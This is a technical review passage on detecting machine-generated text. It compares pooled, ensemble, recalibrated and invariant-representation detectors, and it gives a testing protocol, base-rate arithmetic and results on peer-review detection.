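| Detector | Average over 13 generators | Worst generator | GPT-4 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 81.1% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 58.8% |
| Pooled, all 13 generators | 88.0% | 84.5% | 88.2% | 84.5% |
| Pooled, without four larger versions | 88.2% | 83.6% | 85.9% | 83.6% |
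| Pooled, without GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 79.5% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 83.5% |
| Pooled, without either LLaMA model | 91.6% | 80.8% | 93.2% | 80.8% |

Voting fails on GPT-4 because most of the detectors miss its texts and outvote the few that recognise them. A detector trained on text from many generators can learn that several different patterns each indicate machine-generated text.

Pooling also lowers accuracy compared with training a separate detector for each generator. On news from their own generators, the separate detectors averaged 94.1%, about six points more than the pooled detector, but on film reviews the difference was only about two points. Some of the loss comes from including the LLaMA models. Leaving them out of the training set raised accuracy on GPT-4 from 88.2% to 93.2% (last row). It also raised the average, even though the detector got worse on both LLaMA models, so the average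 alone would have made the narrower training set look better.

Leaving both GPT-3 and GPT-4 out of the training data lowered accuracy far more. Half the test texts were human, so a detector that called everything human would have been right 50% of the time. On articles, this detector's accuracy on GPT-4 was only 42.7%, because it flagged human articles more often than GPT-4's, by about 15 percentage points. On film reviews, its accuracy on GPT-4 was 62.8%. Text from eleven other generators was a poor substitute for text from GPT-4's own family. GPT-3's text was a good substitute, since accuracy on GPT-4 was still 85.9% when the four larger versions, including GPT-4, were left out but GPT-3 remained.

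### What carries over to score classifiers

A fine-tuned detector can learn separate cues for separate generators, while a score classifier, with only a few inputs, should pay more for pooling. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MAGE*, tested both kinds of detector on ten collections of human writing and text from 27 models, which they grouped into seven families. One detector used GLTR's rank features, and another was a fine-tuned Longformer, a language model for long texts. These are their AUROCs:

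| Training generators | Test generators | GLTR features | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family | The same family | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| All seven families | All seven families | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Six families | The seventh family | 0.65 | 0.95 |

Training on pooled text from many generators lowered the GLTR detector's performance by 0.10 and barely lowered the Longformer's. Testing on text from a new generator family lowered the GLTR detector's performance by another 0.09, even though it had trained on six other families. Score classifiers probably also need training data that includes a relative of the new generator, but the high accuracy of ELECTRA detectors trained on pooled text does not carry over to them.

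The pooled GLTR detector also had a badly placed threshold, since it flagged 88% of human texts. One likely reason is that each generator adds machine texts to the training data but no human ones, which raises the predicted probability that any text is machine-generated. Giving human texts more weight in training, or setting the threshold on human texts, would address this.

### A few labelled texts from the new source

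Labelled texts from a new source can be used to move the classifier's threshold or to retrain it. Li and colleagues tried moving the threshold. Their Longformer, trained on nine collections and tested on the tenth, ranked the texts well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but it flagged so many as machine-generated that it correctly identified only 38% of human texts.

They took 0.1% of the data from each collection (four texts, in one case), used it to find a better threshold, and applied the average of these thresholds everywhere:

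| Test | Threshold | Human texts correct | Machine texts correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New domain | Default | 38.1% | 98.8% | 68.4% |
| New domain | Adjusted | 82.9% | 80.5% | 81.8% |
| New generator family | Default | 83.3% | 89.9% | 86.6% |
| New generator family | Adjusted | 86.1% | 89.2% | 87.6% |

Adjusting the threshold gained 13 points on new domains and one point on new generators. For new generators, the default threshold was already close to the best one, so most of the remaining errors came from how the detector ranked the texts.

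Even after the adjustment, the detector wrongly flagged 17% of human texts from new domains. Four texts are enough to show that a threshold is far off, but too few to establish a low false positive rate. With $m$ human texts, the smallest possible p-value under Zhou and colleagues' formula is $1/(1+m)$, so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 texts.

The adjusted Longformer caught 84% of GPT-4 texts from new domains, but only 37% of machine texts after GPT-3.5 had paraphrased the test set sentence by sentence. Li and colleagues counted paraphrased human texts as machine-generated in the second test, which made it harder than detecting paraphrased GPT-4 text alone.

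If a rule ranks the new generator's texts no better than chance, as the ideal rule for A does with B's, the classifier needs new weights, which it must learn from the new generator's texts. Even retraining may not restore the old accuracy, as Liu and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini.

### Weighted ensembles

Another remedy is to combine detectors that use different kinds of evidence, in the hope that a new generator won't defeat them all. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, combined three:

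- a fine-tuned RoBERTa
- a DetectGPT-style score, which a one-input logistic regression converts to a probability
- a random forest with five inputs describing style, such as vocabulary variety and how much sentence length varies

The ensemble outputs a weighted average of the three probabilities, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The program tests every combination of weights in steps of 0.05 and keeps the one with the highest F1 on validation texts. The chosen weights were usually close to 0.55 for RoBERTa, 0.30 for the DetectGPT-style score and 0.15 for the forest.

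The machine-generated text came from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 for training and from GPT-3.5 and Mistral for validation. The test set contained text from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, paraphrased machine text, and human text from research papers. Accuracy was 89.2% with RoBERTa alone, 92.5% with a plain average of the three detectors, and 94.2% with the weighted average. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the detectors rather than from choosing the weights. On a sample of human scientific text, the false positive rate fell from 8.9% with RoBERTa alone to 5.8% with all three detectors. Without the random forest it was 8.6%, so the random forest contributed the most to this reduction, although it was the weakest of the three detectors.

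These figures need some caution because they don't fully agree. Kristanto and colleagues report that the ensemble caught 93.1% of the machine texts in the test, but their separate results for GPT-4, Claude and the paraphrased texts average only 90.6% when weighted by the number of texts. That 2.5-point gap is larger than the 1.7 points gained by choosing the ensemble's weights.

They also tried logistic regression as the combiner. It had no consistent advantage and sometimes overfitted the validation texts, particularly when the test texts came from different generators. The ban on negative weights may partly explain this. In the two-score example, the ideal rule for A fails on B because of its negative weight on $s_2$. Without negative weights, the best rule for A uses $s_1$ alone, which is only slightly worse on A and much better on B.

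Kristanto and colleagues support the ensemble with a theoretical argument that some set of weights has a worst-case error no higher than the best single detector's. This is trivially true, because the ensemble could give that detector all the weight. It doesn't guarantee that a search on validation texts will find good weights for a generator whose output isn't among them. The weights are also the same for every text, whatever its length or subject.

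### Recalibrating the token scores

Most detector scores are averages over tokens, and each token's score is noisy evidence. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (February 2026), Wu, Cheung and colleagues try to reduce this noise before averaging. They found that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and that scores fluctuate most at the start of a text. Their method therefore pulls each token's score towards its neighbours' and gives the first tokens little weight.

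The program first rescales the token scores to lie between 0 and 1 and treats each as the probability $q_t$ that token $t$ is machine-generated. It then updates the log-odds $\ell_t$ of every token ten times:

$$\ell_t \leftarrow \ell_t + \sum_{j \in \{t-1,\, t+1\}} \beta_j \big[a\, q_j - b\,(1 - q_j)\big] \qquad\qquad \beta_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(j - 30)}}$$

The position weight $\beta_j$ is close to 0 for about the first 20 tokens and close to 1 after about the 40th. The method learns four weights from labelled texts, but they affect the log-odds only through two sums, $a$ and $b$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and, late in the text, a token with a probability of 0.4 stands between two tokens at 0.8. One update adds 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 to its log-odds and raises its probability to 0.69. After the last update, the program multiplies the token probabilities by the position weights and passes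 the products to the original detector, which combines them as usual.

The method has so few adjustable numbers that it is unlikely to overfit to one generator. Wu and colleagues also tried a small neural network in its place. The network sometimes performed about as well on text from the training generator, but its performance dropped much more on text from other generators. For log-likelihood and log-rank, most of the improvement came from the position weights, so ignoring the first 30 tokens might achieve much of it.

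*Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, May 2026) added five statistics that describe how the token scores vary over the rest of the text. One is the variance of the scores. The other four are the mean and variance of the score differences between adjacent tokens, and the same two measures for tokens half a text apart. Machine text tends to have lower values on all five. The program divides each statistic's range into ten intervals and looks up the share of training texts in the relevant interval that were machine-generated. It averages the five shares and adds a multiple of the average to the recalibrated score, which in effect makes it a small score classifier with six inputs.

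The table shows how many machine-written essays each version of the log-likelihood detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%. Both versions were trained on GPT4All's essays, and GPT-2 computed the token scores.

| Generator | Original score | February method | May method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4All (training generator) | 46% | 87% | 98% |
| ChatGPT | 69% | 90% | 95% |
| ChatGLM | 93% | 97% | 99% |
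| Dolly | 21% | 55% | 82% |
| Claude | 12% | 40% | 35% |

The gains on Dolly are impressive because neither method had trained on its text. Both versions still miss most of Claude's essays, and the extra statistics make the result slightly worse. Stronger detectors gain less. Binoculars alone caught an average of 84.7% of the machine essays, compared with 89.0% when combined with the February method and 84.5% with the May method.

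How large the improvement looks depends heavily on the metric. Averaged over the essay generators, the February method raised the AUROC of log-likelihood only from 0.96 to 0.98, but it raised the share of machine-generated text caught at a 1% false positive rate from 52% to 78%. The February paper quotes the 52% and 78% figures while discussing a table of AUROCs, so readers could easily mistake them for AUROCs.

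A small drop in AUROC can also accompany a large drop in the share of machine text caught at a low false positive rate. On short answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions on subjects such as health and law, training the February method on GPT-4's answers lowered DetectGPT's average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.81. The share of machine answers caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 38% to 0.6%. The May method raised that share to 70%.

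Recalibration can also hurt detection on a new generator. When trained on GPT4All's essays, the February method raised Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80, but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.59 on Claude's essays and from 0.89 to 0.63 on those of a newer ChatGPT version. Such failures are the exception, as Wu and colleagues report an improvement in 91% of 888 combinations of detector, training generator and test generator. But a user who has no text from the new generator can't tell in advance whether recalibration will help or hurt.

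### Representations that ignore the generator

If a detector fails because it has learned one generator's habits, training could discourage it from learning them. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, do this with a fine-tuned BERT. The model's representation of a text feeds two branches, one for telling human from machine text and one for telling generators apart. Training then works on the branches in three ways:

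1. A penalty on the amount of information in each branch discourages it from keeping details that its task doesn't need.
2. The program mixes features from one text's generator branch into another text's detection branch, and the detector has to classify the result correctly anyway.
3. A classifier tries to identify the generator from the detection branch, and training adjusts that branch to make it fail.

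The team used 20 of the models in Li and colleagues' collection, trained on six families and tested on the seventh. These are the accuracies:

| Family left out of training | GLTR | Ordinary BERT | BERT with two branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 56.9% | 60.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT | 71.8% | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| LLaMA | 75.1% | 83.1% | 88.0% |
| OPT | 75.1% | 82.1% | 89.1% |
| GLM | 77.8% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
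| BigScience | 86.6% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| EleutherAI | 80.2% | 96.7% | 97.2% |

The method helps most where ordinary training does badly, but it doesn't make every new family easy to detect. It scores 68.9% on FLAN-T5, where guessing would score 50%. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need careful tuning and that they don't fully understand which features of a text drive its decisions.

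One of their experiments varied the number of generator families in the training data while keeping the total at 12,000 texts. When the number of families rose from two to five, accuracy on OPT, which was never in the training data, rose from 72.8% to 78.1% for ordinary BERT and from 73.1% to 83.2% for the version with two branches. More variety helped even without more data, though part of the gain could come from which families were added rather than how many.

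Removing information about the generator also limits what the classifier can use. In the two-score example, A and B differ only in how they divide a total of 3 between the two scores. A classifier that may not use anything that distinguishes A from B can use only the sum of the scores, which is the equal-weights rule. That rule suits any generator that raises both scores, but ignoring the differences between known generators doesn't guarantee good results on a new one. Nobody has reported a test of this kind of training with detector scores as inputs.

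### Comparing a text with two reference groups

A statistical test can flag a text only when the evidence is strong enough, whereas a classifier has to label even unfamiliar texts. A two-sample test, for example, checks whether a text differs from a reference collection of human writing. It needs no assumption about the generator, but it also flags human writing that differs from the collection.

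Song, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Kernel Relative Test for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, compare the text with two reference collections, one human and one machine-generated. They flag it only if it is significantly closer to the machine collection. A language model first turns the texts into lists of numbers. The distance between two samples $P$ and $Q$ is then the maximum mean discrepancy:

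$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = E[k(x, x')] + E[k(y, y')] - 2E[k(x, y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from $P$, $y$ and $y'$ come from $Q$, and $k$ is a kernel that measures similarity, like the RBF kernel in an SVM. The distance is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are the same distribution.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.70 within the text being checked, 0.60 within the human collection and 0.55 between the two. The squared distance to the human collection is 0.70 + 0.60 − 1.10 = 0.20. If the average similarity is 0.65 both within the machine collection and between it and the text, the squared distance to the machine collection is 0.05. The test divides the difference, 0.15, by its standard error. With a standard error of 0.05, the result is 3, which gives a p-value of about 0.001, and the test flags the text. If the standard error were 0.15 instead, the p-value would be 0.16 and the test would classify the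 text as human.

Song and colleagues trained a kernel on human and ChatGPT answers from HC3 and tested it on TruthfulQA. When ChatGPT wrote the machine answers, a two-sample test against human references wrongly flagged 88% of the human samples as machine-generated. The relative test flagged no human samples and detected every machine sample. It did equally well when GPT-4 wrote the machine answers, with an AUROC of 1.00.

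The trained kernel was essential to this result. Without it, the relative test flagged 98% of the human samples. The method therefore needs machine text both for the reference collection and for training the kernel, so unfamiliar generators remain a problem.

The test was also easy, since Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.00 on the same GPT-4 samples without training on labelled texts. Each sample contained 512 tokens, so it probably combined several of the short TruthfulQA answers. In a harder trial, GPT-4o rewrote five human essays. Song and colleagues found a workable threshold for the relative test but not for Binoculars, although five essays are too few to show that this threshold would work on others.

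## How should such a detector be tested before anyone relies on it?

A test should resemble the detector's intended use, starting with what counts as machine-generated. A school that bans all AI help and a conference that lets reviewers polish their prose with AI would label the same polished text differently. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues for building and testing detectors for a specific use, because one tuned to common benchmarks may fail at a conference or a university.

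### A test protocol

1. Split the texts by source document. A human text and every machine text made from it, such as a continuation or a rewrite, belong on the same side of the split between training and test. Otherwise the classifier may recognise the document or its topic, and the results will be too high. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, kept all reviews of the same scientific paper together for this reason. Ozaman went further by grouping human passages by topic and assigning whole groups to training or testing.

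2. Match text lengths. This exposes a classifier that mostly measures length. In Ozaman's data, 18.5% of machine passages had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of human ones. Adding two generators with short outputs to the training data raised the share of 50-word human excerpts that a fine-tuned detector wrongly flagged from 24% to 82%. Formatting needs the same care. One generator, gpt-oss-120b, used a special non-breaking hyphen in 42% of its passages, and almost no human passage contained one.

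3. Hold out each generator in turn. Train on all the generators but one, then test on human texts and the missing generator's texts, keeping domains and prompts the same. Run a classifier trained on every generator on the same test texts. The difference shows how much the detector depends on having seen that generator. The rotation should include unrelated model families. When Ozaman left out one of four training generators at a time, a fine-tuned detector still caught at least 94% of the missing generator's texts. Trained on all four, the same kind of detector caught only 48% of passages by KazLLM and 69% by Sherkala, the two Kazakh-built models.

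4. Hold out a domain separately, with the generators unchanged. This exposes a detector that mistakes an unfamiliar kind of human writing for machine text. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on nine of the ten domains in the MAGE benchmark and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. It gave 60% of the human texts a machine probability of at least 0.95. At a 1% false positive rate it caught 59% of machine texts on average, compared with 80% when all the domains were familiar.

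5. Set the threshold on human text alone, using texts that the classifier has not trained on, then leave it unchanged for the test. This exposes a threshold that doesn't carry over to new writers. Reading the 1% point off the test texts' own scores would hide the error, because it moves the threshold to suit each test. The number of human texts also matters. Ozaman set thresholds on 391 passages, so about four high-scoring passages determined where the 1% point fell, and the true false positive rate could lie anywhere between 0.4% and 2.6%.

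6. Report the worst generator as well as the average. An average can look acceptable while the detector misses nearly everything from one generator.

A test should also report false positive rates by text length. *MELD* (2026), a fine-tuned detector, has a stored threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate. The actual rate was 1.6% on all validation texts and 5.5% on those of 192 words or fewer.

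For fine-tuned detectors, the tester should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because a single good run could be luck. Three runs of one of Ozaman's training recipes produced detectors that caught between 32% and 99.7% of machine texts from familiar generators, with each threshold set for a 1% false positive rate.

### Why a high AUROC can hide a weak detector

AUROC compares random pairs of machine and human texts, so every human text counts equally. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends only on the highest-scoring human texts. Suppose 2% of human texts, perhaps contracts and recipes, score higher than every machine text, and the other 98% score lower than every machine text. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags only 1% of human texts has to fall within that top 2%, so the detector flags none of the machine texts.

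The share caught can be low even without such outliers. If human and machine scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC translates into detection as follows:

| AUROC | Machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% |
| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 83% |

Real results can differ greatly from these figures. Shen and colleagues trained one RoBERTa detector on human texts and GPT-3.5's polished versions of them, then tested it on student theses and paper abstracts. Its AUROC was 0.92, so it would have caught 37% under the bell-curve assumption, but it caught only 4%. Another of their detectors, trained on academic text and tested on peer reviews, had an only slightly higher AUROC of 0.95 but caught 83%.

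### One score on four generators

DetectRL is a benchmark of research abstracts, news, stories and restaurant and business reviews, with machine versions by four models from 2023. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*, used it to test detectors trained on one generator at a time. These are the results for average log-likelihood on whole texts, with the share caught at a 1% false positive rate:

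| Test generator | AUROC, trained on PaLM | Caught, trained on PaLM | AUROC, trained on Claude | Caught, trained on Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.79 | 38.4% | 0.21 | 0.1% |
| PaLM | 0.71 | 25.7% | 0.29 | 0.7% |
| ChatGPT | 0.67 | 10.2% | 0.33 | 0.3% |
| Claude | 0.42 | 1.8% | 0.58 | 3.7% |
| Average | 0.65 | 19.0% | 0.35 | 1.2% |

The detector trained on PaLM's text caught Llama-2's texts at more than twenty times the rate it caught Claude's. The average rate of 19% describes none of the four generators well. Training on ChatGPT or Llama-2 instead of PaLM gave exactly the same figures, because the sign of the score's weight stayed the same.

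Training on Claude's text reversed the sign because Claude's texts were usually less predictable than the human ones. This improved detection of Claude's text by two percentage points but made the detector useless on text from the other three generators.

A stronger detector can have the same weakness. RADAR is a fine-tuned detector that its developers trained against a program that disguises machine text. After further training on ChatGPT's texts, it caught 71% of machine texts on average but only 29% of Claude's, although its AUROC on Claude was 0.86. After training on Claude's texts, it caught 93% of them, so Claude's writing was detectable. A test that held out only Llama-2 would have missed the problem, because the ChatGPT-trained version caught 88% of Llama-2's texts.

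### How many flags are right?

The share of flags that are right depends on how common machine text is, as well as on the detector. If a share $\pi$ of the texts are machine-generated, the detector catches a share $T$ of them and its false positive rate is $F$, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 5% of which were written by machines. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human essays. If it catches 80% of the 500 machine essays, it correctly flags 400, so 81% of its flags are right. Suppose students then switch to a new generator, and the detector catches only 20% of the machine essays. It still flags 95 human essays but only 100 machine ones, so 51% of its flags are right.

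In this example, the number of flags falls from 495 to 195. The university could easily conclude that students had stopped using AI, when in fact the evidence against each flagged student had become much weaker.

With the same 5% share of machine essays and 1% false positive rate, 67% of the PaLM-trained log-likelihood detector's flags would be right if Llama-2 wrote the machine essays, but only 9% if Claude did. The share of correct flags also depends on the false positive rate, which is uncertain. For a detector that catches 80% of machine essays, 91% of flags would be right at a false positive rate of 0.4%, and 62% at 2.6%, the two ends of the range from Ozaman's thresholds.

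### Peer reviews as a test case

Several conferences let reviewers use a language model to polish their reviews but not to write the content, so Saha and colleagues tested whether detectors can tell polished human reviews from generated ones.

The human texts were 3,499 reviews of 1,086 papers, all from 2017 or earlier, so they were written without AI help. Language models generated reviews of the same papers from basic or elaborate prompts, expanded key points from a human review, or polished a human review. An easier set used GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B with one prompt for each kind of help. A harder set used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models, with at least four prompts for each kind.

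The thresholds for the untrained scores came from human reviews for earlier conferences, as they would in practice. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors that can label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". Saha and colleagues counted only "AI" as a flag, which gives reviewers the benefit of the doubt. The table shows the share of reviews flagged in the harder set, with unaided human reviews in the last column:

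| Detector | Generated from a basic prompt | Expanded from human key points | Human, polished by AI | Human, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Log-likelihood | 46.0% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

On the easier set, log-likelihood caught 97.8% of reviews generated from basic prompts, and Fast-DetectGPT caught all of them. Both scores would have looked ready to use if the test had included only those two generators and a single prompt.

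Saha and colleagues also trained two classifiers and held out each generator in the harder set. One used boosted trees on 38 features of style, such as sentence length and the share of verbs, rather than detector scores. The other was a fine-tuned RoBERTa. "Caught" refers to reviews generated from basic prompts:

| Generator held out | Style classifier, caught | Style classifier, polished reviews flagged | RoBERTa, caught | RoBERTa, polished reviews flagged |
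|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 4.3% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 3.6% | 100.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7% | 3.7% | 100.0% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.3% | 3.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.3% | 1.3% | 92.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 88.0% | 11.0% | 100.0% | 11.5% |

The style classifier averages 84% over the five held-out generators, but it misses more than half of Llama's reviews. RoBERTa catches nearly everything but flags 11.5% of human reviews that Qwen had polished. A new generator can raise the false positive rate on text it has polished because it wrote some of the words.

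Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce a rule that permits polishing only. At the scale of NeurIPS 2025, a false positive rate of 3% on polished reviews could mean up to 2,250 wrongful accusations. A ban on all AI use would avoid most of these, since Pangram flagged none of the unaided reviews. But many violations would go unnoticed, because Pangram labelled about 75% of polished reviews "Human". It may also make more errors on new unaided reviews, because the ones in the test were public and Pangram could have trained on them.

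### Which kind of detector to choose

An untrained score suits a user who has human texts for setting a threshold but no labelled machine texts. It can't overfit to one generator, though it may still work badly on some generators. Without labelled machine texts, it is also hard to choose a good scoring model. On Ozaman's Kazakh texts, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.93 with a pair of scoring models from the Gemma 4 family and 0.51 with a pair from the Qwen3 family. Results from a popular benchmark are a poor guide, since *MELD* reports an AUROC for Fast-DetectGPT of 0.99 on HC3 but 0.57 on MAGE.

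A score classifier is the better choice when the user has a modest number of labelled texts, a good idea of which generators to expect, and several scores that each catch different texts. It also has to catch more machine-generated texts than its best single input score when both are tested at the same false positive rate on generators left out of its training. Otherwise, the single score is simpler and safer.

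A fine-tuned detector is usually the strongest option when there is plenty of labelled text from the right domain. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on peer reviews written by people and by three language models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught all of GPT-4o's reviews, while Anchor, a detector designed for peer reviews, caught 63.5%. RoBERTa also beat Anchor on text from two generators that neither detector was trained on. On Kazakh text, Ozaman's fine-tuned mDeBERTa caught 98.8% of machine texts from familiar generators while flagging 0.8% of human texts. Binoculars, the best untrained score, caught 50.3% at the same false positive rate. A logistic regression on 23 surface statistics, such as punctuation rates, caught 78.8% but flagged 2.2% of human texts.

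The fine-tuned detector needs regular retraining and human-written texts from every domain where people will use it. Running time is a weaker objection, since in Wu and colleagues' tests on DetectRL, RADAR took 13 seconds to process the test texts, log-likelihood took 54 seconds and DetectGPT took 43 minutes.

Another option is a combined detector, like the one Ozaman released, that flags a text if either an untrained score or a fine-tuned detector's score passes its threshold. The user has to set the two thresholds together, because two detectors that each flag a different 1% of human texts would flag 2% between them. Ozaman's combination caught 58% of KazLLM's texts, up from 46% with the fine-tuned detector alone, but its stricter joint thresholds meant it caught 85% of texts from familiar generators, down from 99%. Whether the combination is the better choice depends on which generators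 the user expects to encounter.
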